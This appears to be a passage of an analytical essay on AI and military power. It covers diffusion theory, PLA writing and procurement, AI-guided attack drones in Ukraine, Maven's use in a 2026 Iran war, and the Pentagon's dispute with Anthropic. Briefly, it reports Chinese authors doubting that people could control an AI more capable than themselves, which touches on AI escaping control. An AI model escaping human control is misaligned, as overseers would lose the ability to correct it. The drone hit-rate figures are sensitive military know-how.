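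Horowitz wrote that early adopters would keep a larger advantage if the most important military uses of AI had no civilian counterpart, or if only the richest countries could afford the computing. Anyone can now download a capable Chinese open-weight model, which fits his main scenario of a smaller early advantage. But very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which fits his exception for computing costs. Access to a model doesn't settle the disagreement, though, because it is about what armies manage to do with the model once they have it.

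The electricity theory gives a less clear answer for the United States and China than it did for Britain and Russia, because China and the United States both have large AI companies and many engineers. Ding tried to measure the difference between the two countries in his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023). He sorted the country rankings in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China's average rank for innovation was 13.8, close to the American 11.9, but its average for diffusion was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. Ding called this China's "diffusion deficit" and expected the American lead in AI to endure.

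Horowitz and Kahn, using newer evidence, worry instead that China may already be ahead in adopting robots. They also point to its AI Plus programme, which aims for widespread use of AI across industries by 2027. Ding's indicators predate that programme. In his testimony, Ding also repeated a judgment that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months", whereas Sebastian Mallaby put the gap at eight months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026). So those who think adoption decides the contest disagree about who is winning it.

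Ding also warned the senators that his evidence mainly concerned economic competition, and that for military power it might be right to put more weight on who innovates first. One of his measures, cloud computing in Chinese firms, is little evidence of whether a PLA brigade trains with its new software. *Engines of power* addresses military power directly, but its evidence stops long before computers.

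### Data and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay have a different reason to expect that armies will struggle with AI. Their paper *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and when one ingredient becomes easier to get, the things needed alongside it become more valuable. Cars, for example, replaced horse-carts but created work for road builders and mechanics. In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a summary for *The National Interest*, they point out that a program can forecast rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the bother of carrying an umbrella.

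Armies at war lack the plentiful data and clear goals that Amazon and FedEx have, and an enemy who knows that an army relies on its data will try to corrupt it. Lindsay (2023) adds that commercial AI depends on stable institutions that may be missing in war. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make armed forces more complex, put more responsibility on junior staff and cause more delay and confusion. Relative power would then depend on the quality of an army's people and managers. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the best results in administration, personnel and logistics, where military work most resembles a company's.

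The point about data holds however capable the model is, because a model cannot analyse what no sensor recorded. The point about judgment is weaker than it was in 2022, because Goldfarb and Lindsay had in mind programs that fill in missing information, whereas today's agents plan and carry out long tasks, making many small choices on the way. Lindsay has not changed his mind, and in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) he put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero because, he argued, computers do not care about anything. Brenner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) also concludes that AI "cannot be relied on for judgment".

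But an AI can plan a good supply route without caring about the war. Choosing the war's aims is different, and governments have reason to keep that choice for themselves however capable AI becomes. In lower-level tasks, AI can reduce the need for skilled people. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, told ChinaTalk that AI guidance in Ukraine lets drone pilots with about 30 minutes of training hit their targets more often than elite crews flying by hand.

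### Slow diffusion and the companies that sell a cure

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI adoption in general is slow. They separate four steps: developers build a model, someone turns it into a product, users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws change to suit it. Each step can go only so fast, and a better model speeds up the later ones very little. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

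They also insist that making a technology available is different from people adopting it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users models that reason at length, fewer than 1% used them on any given day. The Pentagon may be repeating this pattern. On May 1, 2026, it went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight. According to War on the Rocks, it did not add the evaluators, trained staff or lawyers to match.

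Narayanan and Kapoor write about civilian life, and armies have reasons to adopt AI both faster and more slowly than companies do. A general can order units to use a tool without asking customers for permission. But a tool that is wrong one time in fifty may be worth using in an office and unacceptable for picking targets.

People with national security experience mostly agree that adoption will be decisive. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that the senior figures interviewed for it often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

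However, slow adoption does not make a threatened state safe, because it also slows the state's defence. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. A navy that needs decades to replace its submarines could not respond in time.

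Two American defence companies have built a sales pitch on the argument that the technology already exists and the Pentagon is the obstacle to adopting it. Anduril, which makes drones and the software that controls them, complained in its 2022 manifesto "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy" that a Tesla contained more AI than any US military vehicle. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data and targeting software, argued in "The Defense Reformation" (2024) that the way the Pentagon buys had driven out competition and cut the armed forces off from the best commercial technology.

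The companies' diagnosis is credible because Horowitz, who has nothing to sell, says much the same about budgets and bureaucracy. But their proposed remedy is to buy commercial products faster, and they sell those products. Sankar told investors in late 2024 that competing AI models were becoming more alike and that the value lay in the software that puts them to work, which Palantir sells. By Ding and Dafoe's standard, buying more of that software counts as adoption only once units have changed how they work. Lindsay points out that defence contractors also benefit from the rival theory, through warnings that China or Russia might win a race to superintelligence.

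### Could AI do the adopting?

All these arguments depend on people doing the work of adoption. Electrification needed electricians, and the US Army could not keep them because, before the First World War, it paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month when a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. More electrical equipment could not relieve that shortage, but a sufficiently capable AI could train staff, clean up data, write the software that connects a sensor to a gun, and run thousands of simulated battles to find better tactics. A lead in AI would then become a lead in adoption. The comparison with the aircraft carrier would also be much weaker, since the Royal Navy had to work out for itself how best to use carriers, whereas AI could help with that work.

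Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) is their joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Both groups expect AI to spread gradually until there is "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. They agree that strong AGI, if it arrived within a decade, would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could build it without long feedback from the real world, but they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The two groups also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but that prediction failed for mathematics in 2026.

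Mallaby rejects the idea that models will be intelligent enough to arrange their own adoption in a company or an army. He expects fights inside every institution over supervision and liability, along with shortages of data centres and electricity. The history of electrification suggests that he is partly right. AI could have relieved the shortage of electricians, but it would not have persuaded the officers who resisted radio to protect their authority. An AI that proposes decisions threatens that authority more than radio did.

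Before strong AGI arrives, speeding up one step mostly moves the delay to another. In their joint statement, both groups expect this even in AI research: when AI automates one part of the work, other parts hold it up, so research speeds up but not dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI often improves steps that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints still cause the delays. An army must also test its software with live weapons and train its troops, so it has more slow steps than most companies.

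This pattern does not refute the reply, because it comes from people using AI in a process that people still run, and strong AGI could, by definition, also do much of the reviewing, testing and planning that slow such a process. But the pattern does count against the weaker belief that better models are already removing the obstacles.

Some obstacles would remain even then. Suppose that fielding a new weapon takes ten years, six for desk work (design, software and paperwork) and four for factories, live tests and training. An AI that did the desk work ten times faster would cut the total to 4.6 years, and an infinitely fast one would still leave four. Robots might shorten the rest, but someone would have to build them first. A lead of six months, or even two years, would run out before the weapon was ready. The reply is much stronger for cyberattacks and better targeting programs, which are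 nearly all desk work, at least for a force that already has the drones, data links and trained crews to use them.

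## What armed forces have written, bought and used

### Chinese military writing

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide their modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization supplies modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatization links them through data networks. Intelligentization uses AI to make sense of the data and help commanders decide. The PLA expects this last stage to produce intelligentized warfare, in which AI is used throughout sensing, decision-making and weapons. But according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the PLA has issued no official guidance on how such a war would work and keeps its definitions vague on purpose.

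*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) traces much of the PLA's early enthusiasm for AI to 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. PLA strategists, who compare the game to commanding an army, held high-level seminars on the result. Some later predicted a battlefield "singularity", the point at which people can no longer keep up with the speed of combat. Commanders would then supervise the machines and keep ultimate authority, but would not approve each decision.

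The battlefield singularity concerns only speed, whereas "singularity" elsewhere usually refers to runaway AI that surpasses people at everything. Kania specifies that "AI" in her study means narrow AI, and she notes that missile defences on ships are already highly automated. A program with no other ability can track an incoming missile and fire at it before a sailor could. Two armies could reach the battlefield singularity with such software while still far from AGI.

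In January 2025 the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published an article about AGI itself by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large-scale computer war game. Rong and Hu write that many people see today's language models as merely improving existing weapons, but that AGI would be different, mainly because it would speed up science. This is close to Aschenbrenner's reasoning. They also worry that AGI would favour the attacker so strongly that striking first would become the best defence, and urge readers to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI.

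However, Rong and Hu doubt that AGI would be the ultimate deterrent. Nobody has experience with it, so states would find it hard to judge each other's strength. A state would also have to decide whether AGI may fire weapons on its own authority. Allowing this would let a machine decide who lives and dies, but forbidding it would make the threat much weaker. Rong and Hu accept much of the AGI camp's account of how AGI would bring military power, but not its assumption that the winner would stay in charge, because they question whether people could control an AI more capable than themselves.

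Rong and Hu's article shows that senior people in the PLA know the argument about AGI, but it is only one article and doesn't show that the PLA plans around it. Lim counted 2,513 articles in *PLA Daily* in 2025 that mentioned AI or unmanned systems, up from 967 in 2018 (*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, 2026). The English translator of Rong and Hu's article found no visible follow-up to it, and PLA writers moved on to practical matters such as procurement. For RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues reviewed more than 100 PLA-related articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found little about AI escaping control or about escalation, although they caution that the PLA may keep such discussions in restricted journals (*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

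### What the PLA has tried to buy

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, or invitations to bid for work, that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and the paper found none for a major weapons system. The PLA wanted software to combine data from many sensors, suggest targets, predict social unrest abroad and make deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

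In many requests, the PLA sought better ways to detect American ships and submarines. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, reports that China has already placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, and eventually wants to track American submarines around the globe. The PLA isn't waiting for AGI to work on this, but a small software project is far from providing the near-certainty about submarines' locations that a disarming strike would need.

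Another CSET study examines 2,857 award notices for AI-related PLA contracts from the same two years. The notices list 1,560 winners, only 338 of which won more than one contract. Eleven of the 15 most successful bidders were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. But among the 338 repeat winners, firms that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions did. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010. The PLA is evidently trying to draw on civilian industry, as Ding and Dafoe's theory implies it should.

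Both studies cover only unclassified documents, so they would be unlikely to detect a secret AGI programme. They also stop at the end of 2024, just before DeepSeek released R1. A request for proposals is an even weaker sign of military strength than a contract, because the PLA may never receive what it asked for, or may not use it.

Researchers disagree about how much progress the PLA has made with AI. Bresnick and colleagues write that it is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is already producing results, for instance by developing drone swarms that can identify targets and coordinate attacks. Wang and colleagues found reports of units using AI to manage supplies and to train, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up decisions or coordinate groups of machines. That group relied on publications, which may leave out secret successes, whereas procurement documents record what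 the PLA hopes to have. Neither group could measure how well a unit fights with AI.

Bresnick and colleagues also suggest that China's leaders distrust their own officers and may use AI to make up for their inexperience. Articles in *PLA Daily* have rejected this idea. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 that gave the human commander the final say over AI, and 153 in 2025. President Xi Jinping has been removing commanders. By January 2026, five of the six members he had appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, were gone.

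Lim argues that the purges will damage the AI too. An officer who has seen his superiors purged has reason to exaggerate his unit's readiness, and a program that relies on his report will repeat the exaggeration. *PLA Daily* discusses both poor training data and falsified reports, but Lim found no article that linked the purges to the data used for military AI. He expects less trouble for systems that rely on sensors, such as those for targeting or tracking submarines.

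Lim shows that officers have a motive to mislead, but not that false reports have spoiled any military program. A capable AI might expose some false reports by comparing officers' claims with fuel records or satellite images. But the officers would have to allow the comparison, and a leader who punishes bad news may not want the result.

### China's policy on AGI and adoption

China's civilian policy puts more weight on AI adoption than on frontier breakthroughs, according to panellists in discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026). The AI Plus plan of August 2025 set adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are civilian, so meeting them would not show that China's armed forces had changed how they fight.

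In August 2026 CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, concluded that AGI was not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet", but that it was rising on Beijing's list of priorities. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025, goes further and describes AGI as a top-priority project of the Communist Party. However, much of its evidence comes from policy documents that use the ambiguous Chinese term for AGI.

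China might also be pursuing AGI through adoption. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that China is putting AI into robots and drones both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. If this is right, factory robots are evidence that China is pursuing both adoption and AGI, and its adoption targets do not show a lack of interest in AGI.

### Attack drones in Ukraine

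Some of the clearest figures on what narrow AI does in combat come from the war in Ukraine. Many attack drones there carry a camera and an explosive charge, and a pilot wearing goggles steers them into the target. Jamming often cuts the radio link during the final approach. With AI terminal guidance, software on the drone recognises the target and steers the last stretch without the link. Shashank Joshi told ChinaTalk in 2025 that this stretch was usually 100 to 300 metres, and sometimes up to two kilometres.

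Joshi also gave rough hit rates. If each drone hits with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones on average for each hit:

| How the drone is flown | Hit rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, average pilot | 15–20% | 5 to 6.7 |
| By hand, elite pilot | 70–75% | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| With AI terminal guidance | 80% or more | 1.25 or fewer |

Average pilots would need 5,000 to 6,700 ordinary drones to score 1,000 hits, or about 1,250 guided ones. Guidance would save money for a pilot with a 20% hit rate if a guided drone cost less than four times as much as an ordinary one, but for an elite pilot with a 75% hit rate, it would do so only if the guided drone cost less than about 7% more. The main benefit is therefore the short training, about 30 minutes, which matters to an army losing pilots faster than it can replace them.

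The figures are probably too optimistic. Joshi based them on conversations with drone operators and on what he saw from the companies and other groups building the guidance. Companies have reason to quote their best results. If the 80% counts only drones that reached their final approach, the saving is smaller, because jamming, bad weather and mechanical faults bring down many drones before that point.

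Despite these advantages, people still flew most drones in the war by hand, and most drones did not coordinate with one another, according to Wang and colleagues, writing in March 2026. AI guidance was available and apparently effective, but it had not become the normal way to fight. This supports the adoption camp's claim that having a technology is different from using it widely. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio link to jam, which may have reduced the demand for AI.

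Horowitz also pointed out in the same ChinaTalk interview that drones in a coordinated swarm communicate by signals that an enemy can jam or hack. An army might do better with one person overseeing 50 drones that each find their own way over the last two kilometres. The PLA's interest in coordinated machines may therefore lead it towards a weapon that works well in exercises but badly under jamming.

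Russia soon followed Ukraine, and in June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a new Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. If both armies start with a 20% hit rate and one raises it to 80%, that army needs a quarter as many drones per hit as its opponent. It loses this advantage once the opponent also reaches 80%, and both armies then face a deadlier front. Joshi's figures do not show how long Ukraine kept its advantage, but the Russian drone fits Horowitz's expectation that military AI spreads quickly when it is close to civilian technology.

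### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States used AI on a larger scale in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *Newsweek* reported in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) that Palantir's Maven software helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At that pace, seven people working around the clock could still spend ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets, but ten minutes may not be enough to discover that a building's use has changed since the last photograph.

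One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*'s "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. *The Next Web* reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

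The cause matters for the wider dispute. If the intelligence was out of date, a more capable model would have helped only if it had newer information or flagged the old information as suspect, which is Goldfarb and Lindsay's point about data. If officers ignored warnings, the fault lay with command. For an army that wants to adopt AI quickly, over-reliance on AI would be the most troubling explanation, because the software's main benefit is speed, which discourages people from questioning its suggestions.

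The PLA's press concluded from the war that China should adopt AI too. In April 2026 a military commentary said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and that it was "inevitable" the PLA would embrace the technology, according to a *South China Morning Post* story shared by Loosley (2026) in *China’s military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a “turning point”*.

But the war with Iran is poor evidence that AI decides who wins. The United States would have been far stronger in the air even without Maven, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. In Ukraine the two sides are more evenly matched, but the AI is narrow and both have it. No country has yet fought a war with a large lead in general AI, let alone against a nuclear-armed rival that was otherwise its equal, so neither war can confirm or refute Aschenbrenner's prediction.

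### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When the war began, the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The company's terms banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept all lawful uses. It refused on February 26, two days before the first strikes on Iran. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

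The courts later narrowed the government's measures but did not require the Pentagon to resume using Claude. On August 27 a federal judge blocked a broader campaign in which the government had told other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and military contractors to stop even unrelated business with it. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude itself (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in a separate challenge, voting two to one to let it keep Claude out of its information systems, including where contractors had built it in (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

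The 180 days ran out on September 2. Nine days later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon still had classified work to move. Replacing one supplier's model would therefore take more than six months, although the lawsuits may have slowed the process.

Bresnick and colleagues see the dispute as a handicap in the competition with China, because the Pentagon needs the leading AI companies' engineers as well as their models. The Pentagon replies that it cannot let a supplier decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. On either view, a country's companies can build some of the best models in the world while its armed forces struggle to use them.

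It is less clear how much capability the Pentagon lost, because it had approved other suppliers of frontier models in May. If it can replace one model with another within a year, no single company's lead matters much at present. But if only one company had AGI, the government could not turn to a competitor and would have to accept the company's terms or take control of the AGI. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of the leading AGI project before superintelligence arrives, but the Pentagon's experience with Claude suggests that a takeover could use up months of any lead the country had.
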